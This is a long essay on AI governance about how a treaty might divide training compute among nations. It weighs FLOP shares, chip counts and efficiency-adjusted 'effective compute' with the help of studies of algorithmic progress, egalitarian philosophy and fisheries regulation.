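Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separated two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that training a model to a given level gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

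Pilz and colleagues model AI progress in two steps. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. Both rates improve over time. They follow a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount and benefiting equally from every improvement. The large investor is the first to train a model with each new ability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches that ability, the large investor has moved on to something better.

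The access effect limits how long a small share can keep a nation from gaining any particular ability. Suppose a nation has a tenth of Ardia's operations and uses the same methods. It can match Ardia's current best model in about 25 months if efficiency triples every year, or in about 15 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year. A compute cap in FLOP therefore delays dangerous abilities in nations with small shares, and the delay gets shorter as g rises.

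Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant spending is unrealistic, because AI companies increased their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and the largest investors accounted for most of the increase. A compute budget would make the assumption much more realistic. With fixed FLOP shares, Ardia could extend its lead only through better methods, not by training on more compute every year.

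Ho and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how much a gap in effective compute matters. On their capability scale, tripling compute adds about 0.18 units, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Ardia's threefold lead over Corvia under a FLOP budget therefore equals about four months of recent progress, and its 7.5-fold lead under a chip count equals about seven months, or a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Given the spread between Llama families, the threefold lead could equal anywhere from two to five months.

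*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a lead eventually stops mattering. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, two developers whose effective compute keeps growing will both approach that limit, even if one's compute grows exponentially faster. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if performance rises extremely slowly with effective compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute.

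One example compares two software engineers. The first checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the AI's success rate can't exceed 100%. The second wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, which has no upper limit. The first engineer will eventually stop caring which model does the work, but the second will always want the larger one.

In the example, Corvia's models would make about 18% more mistakes than Ardia's on a fixed task, using the rule of thumb that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. This difference stops mattering as both nations improve and their models make very few mistakes. The difference in the length of task their models can complete would still matter. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts this length fairly well, measured by the time the task takes a person. By their formula, Ardia's models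 could handle tasks about twice as long as Corvia's. When Corvia's models could work alone for a day, Ardia's could work for two days, and when Corvia's could work for a month, Ardia's could work for two months.

So slightly worse models would probably be good enough for Corvia's hospitals, but they might not be for its army. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading or lawsuits, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

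### Do rich laboratories make most of the gains?

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but later argue that the gains are unequal. Large investors can hire big teams of leading researchers, who often find improvements first, and some of these investors design their own chips. If they found most improvements and kept them to themselves, the leading nation's methods would improve faster than everyone else's, and the ratio that the lag formula treats as constant would grow.

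Secrecy is the most obvious reason to believe this. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it published almost none of these for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods increasingly spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. People change jobs more easily within a country than across borders, so secrets probably spread faster among American companies than from America to China.

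*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) explains why secrecy can reinforce a lead. In its model, competitors advance through small refinements and occasional larger leaps. Anyone can refine the best solution if it is public, but only its owner can if it is secret. Everyone else then has to surpass it without seeing it, which is harder than refining it.

Research effort at the leading companies has also grown quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that their staff grew about 2.4 times a year, while its pooled estimate for efficiency is 2.5 times. Similar growth rates over a few years don't prove that one causes the other. But if laboratories did need to hire that quickly to sustain the efficiency gains, a nation that couldn't expand its research teams as fast would gradually fall behind.

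### The cost of experiments

Finding better methods takes compute, which could give rich laboratories another advantage. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Excluding improvements that needed almost no operations, the compute per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware got cheaper. If the trend continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

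Yet half of the 36 improvements could have been made with no more than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing some of these required many chips. The experiments for the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older NVIDIA chips. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would finish them in three and a half hours.

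Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. This seems right for countries like Bresna, where even the 2028 requirement of 1,000 H100s would be less than 2% of the country's 60,000 H100-equivalents under a chip count. The same requirement would be a real obstacle for the country with 1,000 A100s discussed earlier, which could run about four such projects a year if it used its chips for nothing else.

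The estimates probably understate the total compute needed, because Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. Failed attempts and later tests at full scale are mostly missing, and so are closed laboratories' unpublished discoveries. However, researchers with less compute might have found ways to test the same ideas with less of it.

### Gains that grow with size

An improvement may also be worth more to whoever trains the largest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the changes that language model developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the changes one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the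 Transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

That is far less than the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study of language models estimated for the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of training runs, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in larger runs. By extrapolation, that advantage was about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also mattered more in large runs. For very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware.

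Developers with large budgets appear to have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. The exact numbers are uncertain because the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also do better than estimated, since nobody has searched for the best way to train large ones as thoroughly as for Transformers.

If they are right, the allocation unit matters more than the simple formula suggests. Under equal FLOP shares, Ardia, Bresna and Corvia could all train models of the same size, and each would get the full benefit of a method that works best in large runs. Under equal chip counts, Ardia could train with about four times as many operations as Bresna, and a design that makes better use of size would turn that advantage into a larger gap in model quality.

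Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that limits on compute could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms, because some good ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run. Barnett's sample suggests a smaller effect. A cap that did slow discovery would reduce g and make nations more equal at any given lag.

### AI systems that do research

Pilz and colleagues add in a footnote that if AI models become good enough to help much with research on algorithms and hardware, the companies with the best models could use many copies of them to extend their lead.

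A nation with a lead in capability could use its better models as AI researchers, which would make its algorithms improve faster. Suppose Ardia's and Bresna's algorithms both improve threefold a year until Ardia's better models raise its rate to fourfold. After five years at the new rate, Ardia's lead would be 4.2 times as large as if the rates had stayed equal. A chip budget, unlike a training budget, would make Ardia choose between running AI researchers and training its next model. Nobody has measured how much AI researchers would speed up a nation's algorithmic progress, so the fourfold rate is only an illustration.

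### How quickly methods spread

A good deal of evidence points the other way. All 36 improvements in Barnett's list were public, and DeepSeek used 17 of them. At most five of those 17 came from DeepSeek itself, and Barnett thinks even that overstates its contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work. A company could therefore build one of the world's best open models mostly from methods that others had published.

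Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also show how fast abilities spread. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cyber security the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, so open models don't catch up equally fast in every field.

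Distillation and published weights help followers too, but they do much less to help a nation take the lead. If Ardia stopped publishing and selling its best models, Corvia would still have its old methods.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* comes closest to separating shared progress from private knowledge. It compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for training compute, it split the remaining differences between the date, the developer and the individual model. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective, or roughly 3.5 times a year. The regression shows no further gain after the first half of 2024, though its margins of error are wide enough to allow for some.

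The study also looked at the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score. The compute behind it fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and company-specific advantages each accounted for about half of the drop. Companies therefore keep a large part of their gains, at least for a while.

The richest laboratories were not the most efficient, however. Compared with small developers, Microsoft and NVIDIA got about 60 times as much out of each operation, OpenAI about 10 times, Google 6, Meta 5 and DeepSeek 2.3. (Most of these figures are converted from the study's published coefficients.) Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and Alibaba's Qwen team, got about 23 and 7 times as much. The study finds weak evidence that makers of smaller models are more efficient. Its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish these companies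 statistically from small developers. The study also counts help from a larger "teacher" model as a company-specific advantage, so part of the high scores may come from uncounted compute.

Among the best models, compute mattered far more than secret methods. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best 2023 model in the data and GPT-4.5, and that growth alone can explain the whole improvement. Rich laboratories had better models largely because they could afford more compute, which a budget would equalise.

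### Why a capability lag is not an efficiency lag

The lag formula needs an efficiency lag, but almost all published estimates are of capability lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Putting seven months into the formula would be a mistake, because a capability lag can come from training with fewer operations as well as from worse methods.

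Capability lags are also hard to measure. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a small difference in score can represent several months of work, especially on a test with a maximum score. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

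A single index can give two estimates of how far one group of models lags another. Epoch AI says that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. But it also says that the best models improve by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in jumps, so the estimate depends on whether the analyst measures the time to the nearest stronger model, the nearest weaker one or, as scaling01 prefers, a smooth line drawn through them all.

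If a follower's best model is four months behind the leader's, the gap in effective compute is about threefold on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Judging the follower's methods from this gap requires knowing how many operations the follower used.

| Follower's training FLOP compared with the leader's | Follower's efficiency compared with the leader's | Efficiency lag if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | One third | 12 months behind |
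| One third | The same | None |
| One tenth | 3.3 times as high | 13 months ahead |

A follower four months behind in capability can therefore be a year behind the leader in methods, level with it or a year ahead. In the first row, the follower has the leader's compute but year-old methods. It would look only four months behind at the recent pace of progress, because capability has grown through both better methods and much larger training runs. If a treaty froze everyone's operations, only methods would improve, and the follower would need a full year to reach the leader's current capability.

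Epoch AI's table also lists estimates of training compute for some models, which makes a few direct comparisons possible.

| American model | Chinese model | Index scores | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.0 and 142.2 | 3.3 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 140.8 and 145.8 | 4.9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 |
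| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 150.0 and 148.2 | 6.6 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Three months of progress at g = 3 would explain a reduction of only about a quarter. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, but it used about an eleventh of the operations. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b used almost the same compute, and the Chinese model scored five points higher. On these figures, the Chinese developers look more efficient than the American ones.

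There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the scores overlap in all three pairs. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so the model may not reflect its best methods. The Chinese developers may also have distilled American models, which their FLOP figures would not show. The regression in the *Secret Sauce* study points in the other direction, with OpenAI about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, and Google about equal to DeepSeek, among the larger models of the major developers. But those results depend on outside guesses about how much compute OpenAI used, and on older models that didn't reason before they answered.

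The effect of an equal FLOP budget would depend on why the United States leads. Its seven-month lead in capability corresponds to roughly a sevenfold gap in effective compute. If American companies train with ten times as many operations, as the GPT-5 and Kimi pair suggests, the difference in compute more than explains the lead. An equal FLOP budget would then erase it and might even put China ahead. If the lead comes mostly from better methods, the United States would stay in front for as long as China's efficiency lag lasted. The American government would want to know which is true before signing and could ask its own companies for their training records, but China's negotiators would have to guess about the American side.

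## Should a fair share count what a nation holds or what it can do with it?

An equal FLOP budget gives Norland and Sudria 5 × 10^26 operations each, but Norland's methods get twice as much out of every operation. Sudria's delegation might call this unfair because its models will be worse. Norland's might reply that both countries received the same thing and that Sudria is responsible for its own research. Philosophers have had a very similar disagreement since the late 1970s about whether a just society gives people equal goods or makes them equally able to live well. Hardly any of them had relations between countries in mind, so their arguments need some care when applied to nations.

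### Equality of what?

The economist Amartya Sen named the debate in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979). His main example is a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction from any income as someone else, and he asks what different theories would do for that person.

Utilitarians want the largest total satisfaction. If an extra pound gives more satisfaction to someone Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard" than to a disabled person, they would give it to the wizard. The disabled person then has less money and gets less out of it. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later work, compared people by their "primary goods", such as rights, income and wealth, which anyone would want whatever their plans, so under his rule a disability makes no difference to what a person gets. A society that equalised satisfaction would pay the disabled person more,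 but only while they were unhappy. A cheerful person who can't walk would get nothing extra, while someone who needs champagne and caviar to feel normal would get a great deal.

Sen thought that all these theories overlooked what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat properly and take part in the life of the community. He called these abilities "basic capabilities", which are unrelated to the capabilities of an AI model. People differ in how well they turn goods into such abilities because of their health, climate, work or body size, so equal goods can leave them very unequal in what they can do. Sen thought Rawls was wrong to treat goods as the advantage itself, a mistake he called "fetishism". The rate at which a person turns a good into something they can do is now usually called a conversion factor.

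### Algorithms as a conversion factor

FLOP and chips are resources, like income in Sen's example, and algorithmic efficiency works like a conversion factor. Anyone who agrees with Sen about the disabled person would object similarly to equal FLOP shares. Equal effective compute would give Norland 3.3 × 10^26 operations and Sudria 6.7 × 10^26, so they could train equally good models.

A utilitarian negotiator would put the operations wherever they achieved most. If effective compute is what matters, every operation is worth twice as much in Norland, so Norland should get all 10^27, leaving Sudria behind in both methods and operations, like Sen's disabled person. If the aim is instead the highest combined capability score, an equal FLOP split is best. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of FLOP, so one more operation adds k ÷ FLOP to a nation's score, however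 good its methods are. Two nations with the same number of operations therefore gain equally from one more, and the total is highest when the split is equal. This defence of equal FLOP shares depends on the shape of the capability curve, and Sen calls a similar coincidence in utilitarianism "egalitarianism by serendipity".

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin regards a division as equal if it passes an "envy test", meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of resources than their own. The title of his 1981 article on the subject, *Equality of Resources*, doesn't by itself make him a supporter of FLOP shares. Class notes from Pomona College explain how an auction could produce an equal division. People bid for what they want, and anyone who preferred another bundle would have bid for that one instead.

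Equal FLOP shares pass the envy test if the bundles contain only operations. But according to *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989), Dworkin counts people's mental and physical powers as resources, along with their property. By analogy, a nation's training methods belong in its bundle, and equal FLOP shares then fail the test because Sudria would swap its operations and methods for Norland's. Equal effective compute passes for training, because the two bundles produce equally good models. It could still fail if the budget also covered inference, because Norland's better training methods might not reduce the compute it needs to serve customers, and it would then envy Sudria's larger allowance.

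Dworkin deals with disability through an imaginary insurance market. As *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (Pomona College, 2017) describes it, we first ask how much cover against a disability the average person would have bought before anyone knew who had it. The state then collects those premiums and pays people who have the disability.

Negotiators could ask the same about falling behind in algorithms, supposing neither delegation knew which country would have the better methods. With a twofold gap, moving from equal FLOP to equal effective compute would make the leader lose about 0.07 points on the scale of Ho and colleagues and the follower gain about 0.05. Delegations with an even chance of being either would lose slightly on average, as people do when they insure a house, and a cautious government might accept that. With a tenfold gap, the leader would lose 0.29 points and the follower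 would gain only 0.10, and few delegations would insure themselves fully on those terms. So Dworkin's method probably supports a partial adjustment, with less reason for a full one when the gap is large.

Dworkin would not compensate people for expensive tastes. His example is Louis, who needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people. Cohen, a political philosopher who accepted much of Dworkin's egalitarianism, would also not compensate Louis, but only because Louis deliberately taught himself to like these things. Cohen would compensate people who can't help having an expensive taste.

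Algorithmic efficiency leaves out some conversion factors, such as the number of languages a nation must serve. Suppose Sudria has forty languages and Norland one, so Sudria needs more training to serve its people equally well. Someone following Dworkin could treat a wish for models in one's own language as a taste and give Sudria no extra operations for it. Cohen would probably give Sudria more, since nobody there chose to be born in a country with forty languages. If the treaty tested models only in English, Sudria's rating would not reflect this extra need.

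### Nations and persons

All these theories are about people, and it is unclear why a nation should have a claim to equality on its own account. Dworkin, quoted in The New York Review of Books, held that a government is legitimate only if it shows equal concern for all its citizens, but that is a state's duty to its own people. *Dignified Morality* (2014), an Oxford working paper, notes that he did not ask people with plenty of oil to share its value with people on the other side of the globe. Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of both Dworkin and Cohen, goes further in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argues that the global economy gives people obligations to fellow workers in almost every country, but she leaves the international side of her theory for another occasion.

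Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, extends Dworkin's idea to the whole world, giving every individual a claim to an equally valuable share of the earth's natural resources. Chips and algorithms are not natural resources, as their makers will point out, but a cap divides the right to compute. The treaty creates that right, so no country can claim a larger share on the ground that it produced it. Brown also concedes that the principle has little force until somebody can compare the value of different bundles of resources. Effective compute has the same difficulty in another form.

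If fair shares are owed to individuals, the sharing rule can matter more than the unit. Suppose Norland has 10 million people, Sudria has 100 million, and Norland gets twice as much effective compute from each operation. Equal FLOP shares per nation would give each Norlander 20 times as much effective compute as each Sudrian. Equal effective compute per nation would cut that to 10 times. Giving each person equal effective compute would require Sudria to have 20 times as many operations as Norland. A delegation that demanded effective compute in the name of equality would therefore need to justify also insisting on equal shares per nation.

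A fair national share also might not reach the nation's people. A government could give all of it to the army or to one company. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe the concern that AI's benefits will go mainly to owners of capital rather than workers, and mainly to rich countries. They add that people need computers, reliable internet access and mobile coverage to use AI at all. These are also conversion factors, because they affect what a person can do with a model. Sen's question is about individuals, and a Sudrian farmer without a phone signal gains nothing from equal effective compute.

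Algorithms also differ from disabilities because they are easy to pass on. Norland's researchers could explain a better training method to Sudria's in an afternoon. Cohen's rule is that if somebody could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it, society should subsidise the effort, and should compensate them for living with it only if overcoming it would cost more. Norland could publish its method, and both countries would be level with 5 × 10^26 operations each. The alternative is to transfer 1.7 × 10^26 operations a year from Norland to Sudria for as long as the gap lasts. Dennis and colleagues list information about training algorithms among the resources that countries could share. However, Norland's companies would lose a trade secret, and a government that wanted the cap to limit dangerous models would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that made everyone's training more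 efficient.

### Is efficiency deserved?

Cohen wants to remove disadvantages for which people are not responsible, so he separates those who get little out of their resources because of their choices from those who get little because of bad luck. One man spends too much on food because he can't be bothered to walk from an expensive London grocer to the street market. Another needs twice the normal income because half of it pays for kidney dialysis. Cohen argues that asking everyone else to subsidise the lazy shopper would exploit them, whereas the kidney patient has a claim to their help. Many people fall in between, such as the habitually grumpy, who may or may not be able to help it.

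Norland's advantage could have come about in many ways, and Cohen's distinction gives Sudria a stronger claim in some cases than in others.

| Why Norland's methods are twice as good | Sudria's claim to more operations |
|---|---|
| Both began with the same chips and schools, and Norland spent more on research | None, unless today's citizens should not answer for past governments |
| Norland had ten times as many chips for years before the treaty | Strong |
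| Norland's companies hired researchers whom Sudria had educated | Fairly strong, though Sudria might have paid them better |
| Norland built on Sudria's published research and kept its own secret | Strong, and publication would be the natural remedy |
| A third country refused to sell Sudria chips | Strong, unless Sudria's own conduct caused the embargo |

The evidence on real AI developers fits several rows. Some of it supports desert. Barnett found that half of the 36 improvements he studied needed no more than eight H100s, so researchers in many countries could have found them. *Secret Sauce* found that the richest laboratories were not the most efficient, as they would have been if efficiency came only from money. Good training methods also take years of work and many failed experiments, and a country that paid for those has some reason to keep the result.

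Other evidence suggests that much of the advantage comes from earlier advantages. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the largest gains from new algorithms appear only in large training runs, which favours whoever already has the chips. Companies also use profits from earlier models to buy better data. A nation may be efficient in 2027 partly because it was rich in compute in 2020, and its laboratories can attract talented people from countries that are neither.

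Anderson would distrust any attempt to separate the two. She regards an economy as joint production, in which it is arbitrary to credit particular people with particular parts of the output. She points out that the basketball player Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. Algorithms fit this view well. DeepSeek, for example, relied mostly on methods that others had published. But if nobody can say who earned an improvement, Norland could ask why Sudria should get credit for it.

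Cohen suggests how to proceed when the parts are hard to separate. Rawls had doubted that anyone could reward effort fairly, because natural talent and good fortune influence how hard people try. Cohen replies that difficulty in measuring the deserving part is a poor reason to give it no reward when a partial reward is possible. A treaty could likewise adjust for part of the efficiency gap. If the negotiators used the square root of the efficiency ratio, Norland would get 4.1 × 10^26 operations and Sudria 5.9 × 10^26, and Norland would still have about 1.4 times as much effective compute as Sudria.

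Another of Cohen's cases, Jude, supports this kind of compromise. Jude had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights, but he still needs less money than others to be equally happy. Cohen would give him enough to travel to Spain. He also thinks it reasonable for Jude to accept somewhat less than the normal income, because he is lucky enough to get so much out of his money. By the same reasoning, an efficient nation would get less than an equal share of FLOP, but its share would not have to be cut until its effective compute only matched that of other nations.

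If Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones, as the comparisons of individual models tentatively suggested, Jude resembles China more than the United States. A full adjustment would then take operations from China, which had learned to manage with less compute, and give them to the United States, which had never needed to. Sen's argument for helping the poor converter assumes that poor converters are worse off overall, which need not be true of a rich country that wastes compute.

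### Sharing out a benefit or a danger

Negotiators might want a compute budget because they see compute as a source of wealth and want everyone to have a fair portion, or because they see it as a source of danger and want nobody to create too much danger. Under either aim, a budget measured in effective compute gives Norland fewer operations than Sudria, but the arguments and the numbers differ.

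| Aim | Norland's operations | Sudria's operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10 × 10^26 |
| Share a benefit: equal effective compute from the same total | 3.3 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 10 × 10^26 |
| Limit a danger: at most 5 × 10^26 reference FLOP each | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |

If the budget shares out a benefit, equal effective compute gives the two nations the same opportunity to train good models and leaves them to decide how to use it. Cohen's principle is similar, since he wants people to have equal access to advantage and accepts inequalities that come from their choices. The case for equal effective compute is weaker for countries that don't train models, because the number of chips they have for inference matters more to them than anybody's training methods.

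A treaty meant to spread benefits might not need to divide compute. Dennis and colleagues discuss two alternatives: giving countries access to advanced AI systems, and sharing some of the profits or tax revenue. A poor country that can't afford to train models might benefit more from either than from a right to train them.

If the budget shares out a danger, each nation's share permits it to impose some risk on the others. That risk comes from what models can do, and Norland gets more capable models out of each operation, so counting FLOP understates the risk it contributes. Effective compute corrects for this, much as climate treaties count a tonne of methane as many tonnes of carbon dioxide. Whether Norland deserves its efficiency no longer matters, because its models are equally dangerous whether its researchers developed their methods through hard work or stole them.

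Norland could still object that effective compute is a crude measure of danger. It doesn't reflect how carefully a company tests its models or guards their weights. General benchmarks may also miss the abilities that matter most, so A would have to come from tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. If the main worry is a single very capable model, a limit on each run, adjusted for efficiency, would address that more directly than a national share.

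The two aims conflict in Sudria's case. Sharing the benefit means raising Sudria to Norland's level, which also creates a second country able to train whatever Norland can. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI resources can spread dangerous capabilities and intensify the race between developers, but they also think offers of access could persuade countries to accept safety rules. Sudria might sign a limit on dangerous training in return for cheap use of Norland's models. The parties would then need effective compute only to measure the danger.

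### Objections to adjusting for efficiency

Norland's most natural complaint is that the adjustment penalises innovators, because its taxpayers fund research that doubles its efficiency and its allowance is then halved. Under a benefit budget this complaint has some force, since Norland probably earned part of its advantage, and a partial adjustment would address it. Under a danger budget, the rule is meant to hold Norland's total capability steady, so the smaller allowance is the intended result.

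Another objection is that equality may hold back the leading nation without helping any other. Suppose Sudria owns only enough chips for 5 × 10^26 operations a year. Equal effective compute entitles it to 6.7 × 10^26, more than it can use, and cuts Norland to 3.3 × 10^26. Sudria would train the same models as before, and Norland would train worse ones. Critics of equality have long complained about such waste, and Anderson reports that recent egalitarians avoid it by permitting inequalities that benefit the worst off, or at least don't harm them. Under that rule, Norland could use the 1.7 × 10^26 operations that Sudria leaves idle. But if those operations would train a dangerous model, it would be sensible to hold Norland back.

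Effective compute would also let a measuring body decide what each nation may have. Cohen makes fun of a similar problem with equalising happiness, imagining an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls at the door to ask whether the householder is unusually happy today. He treats this as a practical objection, since even if the intrusion is intolerable, happiness may still be the right thing to equalise. Sudria could make the same reply about effective compute. The reply is fair in philosophy but weak in a negotiation, where a plausible error in A could double a nation's allowance. Most of the people best qualified to do the rating would also come from the leading nations' laboratories.

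A treaty that followed Cohen closely would be even harder to apply, because the raters would have to measure the gap and then decide how much of it was Sudria's fault. Anderson thinks such judgements are demeaning and intrusive when a state makes them about its citizens. She also objects that they make people claim help on the grounds that they are inferior to others. Sudria's government would have to argue every year that its researchers were worse than Norland's, while its AI companies told customers the opposite. A rating based only on the size of the gap would avoid the inquiry into fault, but it would still require the embarrassing evidence.

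### Chips and independence

Anderson thinks the debate about luck misses the point of equality. She cares about relations between people, and wants a society in which nobody lives at the mercy of another's will. She therefore thinks citizens should have enough of Sen's capabilities to stand as equals, which does not always require everyone to have the same amount. Everyone needs one vote, and everyone in the United States needs to be able to read English, but it does no harm if only a few people have doctorates in literature.

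On this view, the twofold gap between Norland and Sudria matters less than what Norland could do with it. A model that could shut down Sudria's power grid would put Sudria at Norland's mercy in a way that slightly better hospital software would not, and Sudria would have good reason to object to that gap in capability even if the two nations had equal shares of FLOP. The treaty would have to guarantee every nation a minimum and prevent any lead large enough for coercion. Neither requires equal shares in any unit, though somebody would have to decide how much is enough, and that amount would rise as the leaders improved.

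Dennis and colleagues call one motive for benefit sharing "technological self-determination". They fear that most countries will depend on foreign AI systems over which they have little influence, and that powerful states could use access to those systems to pressure them. Anyone who shares this fear has a reason to want chips, however much effective compute they yield. Suppose Norland offers Sudria either 100,000 chips in Sudria or the use of 300,000 identical chips in Norland, along with Norland's best methods. The second offer is worth six times as much in effective compute, but Norland could withdraw it during a trade dispute. Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad have been in roughly this position since Washington's rule of November 2026.

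Owning chips gives a country only limited independence. If it can't make them, it has to import replacements and spare parts, and under an embargo its stock soon falls behind everyone else's. Still, nobody abroad can switch off the chips it already has, and they could keep hospitals, banks and tax offices running on an older open model for some time. This is a reason for every country to have a minimum number of working chips under its own control, but only a weak reason for every country to have the same number, since a country that could already run its essential services would gain little more independence from another 100,000 chips it couldn't replace.

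## What happened when other agreements chose their unit?

When governments limited fishing, missiles and uranium enrichment, they mostly counted equipment or the time spent using it, which caused a problem when the equipment improved. For greenhouse gases, they convert amounts of different gases into a common unit, and scientists still argue about the conversion.

### Days at sea

Fisheries managers want to limit how many fish die, but boats are easier to watch than fish. Many managers have therefore limited the number of vessels, their engine power or the days they may spend at sea. One common unit is the kilowatt-day, which is engine power multiplied by days at sea. A boat with a 500-kilowatt engine that fishes for 200 days uses 100,000 kilowatt-days. Biologists relate this fishing effort to the fish with a formula:

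F = q × f

Here f is the effort, q (the catchability) is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches, and F is the resulting fishing mortality. The formula for effective compute has the same form, with algorithmic efficiency in place of q. A limit on effort keeps fishing mortality steady only if catchability stays the same.

In practice q rises, because owners buy satellite navigation, echo-sounders, better nets and better engines. Researchers call this "technological creep". Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia examined more than 50 studies and found an average rise of 2% a year, as SeafoodSource reported. *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, a review of equipment on commercial boats, estimated 3.2%. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* calculated 3.5%, with slower creep in industrial fleets than among small-scale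 fishers.

| Estimate | Creep per year | Years for a boat's catching power to double |
|---|---|---|
| Palomares and Pauly | 2% | 35 |
| *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* | 3.2% | 22 |
| *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, all fleets | 3.5% | 20 |
| The same, industrial fleets | 1.4% | 50 |
| The same, artisanal fleets | 5% | 14 |

If technology raises a boat's catching power by 3.2% a year, then after ten years a fixed allowance of 200 days will yield the catch that once took 274 days, assuming the stock stays the same size. Managers often miss this increase because, according to the UBC Institute for the Oceans and Fisheries, they tend to rely on short studies of nominal effort, such as the number of longline boats in one year, which leave out what the technology adds.

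Owners who could pay for new equipment gained from this. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity* studied French tuna boats in the Indian Ocean, which set their nets around drifting floats that attract fish. It warns that when owners modernise their vessels, with subsidies or their own money, the extra catching power can undermine programmes to cut capacity or effort. The most advanced fleet doesn't always gain most, though. In the table, artisanal boats improved more than three times as fast as industrial ones, perhaps because they started with so little equipment.

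One way to fix a flawed unit is to weight it. Eight Pacific island states sell fishing days to foreign tuna fleets. A day by a vessel longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days of the allowance, while a day by one shorter than 50 metres uses half a day. This weighting is roughly like using TPP to compare chips. It accounts for a vessel's size but not for improvements in its equipment, such as a better echo-sounder.

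The more thorough fix is to limit the catch. Under a quota in tonnes, a boat that becomes twice as effective fills its quota in half the time and then has to stop. Its owner saves fuel and wages but catches no more fish. A single quota for the whole fleet is not enough, because each boat then races to catch fish before the others do. By the early 1990s, the Alaskan halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year. In 1995 regulators gave each owner a share of the total catch, and the season grew to about eight months.

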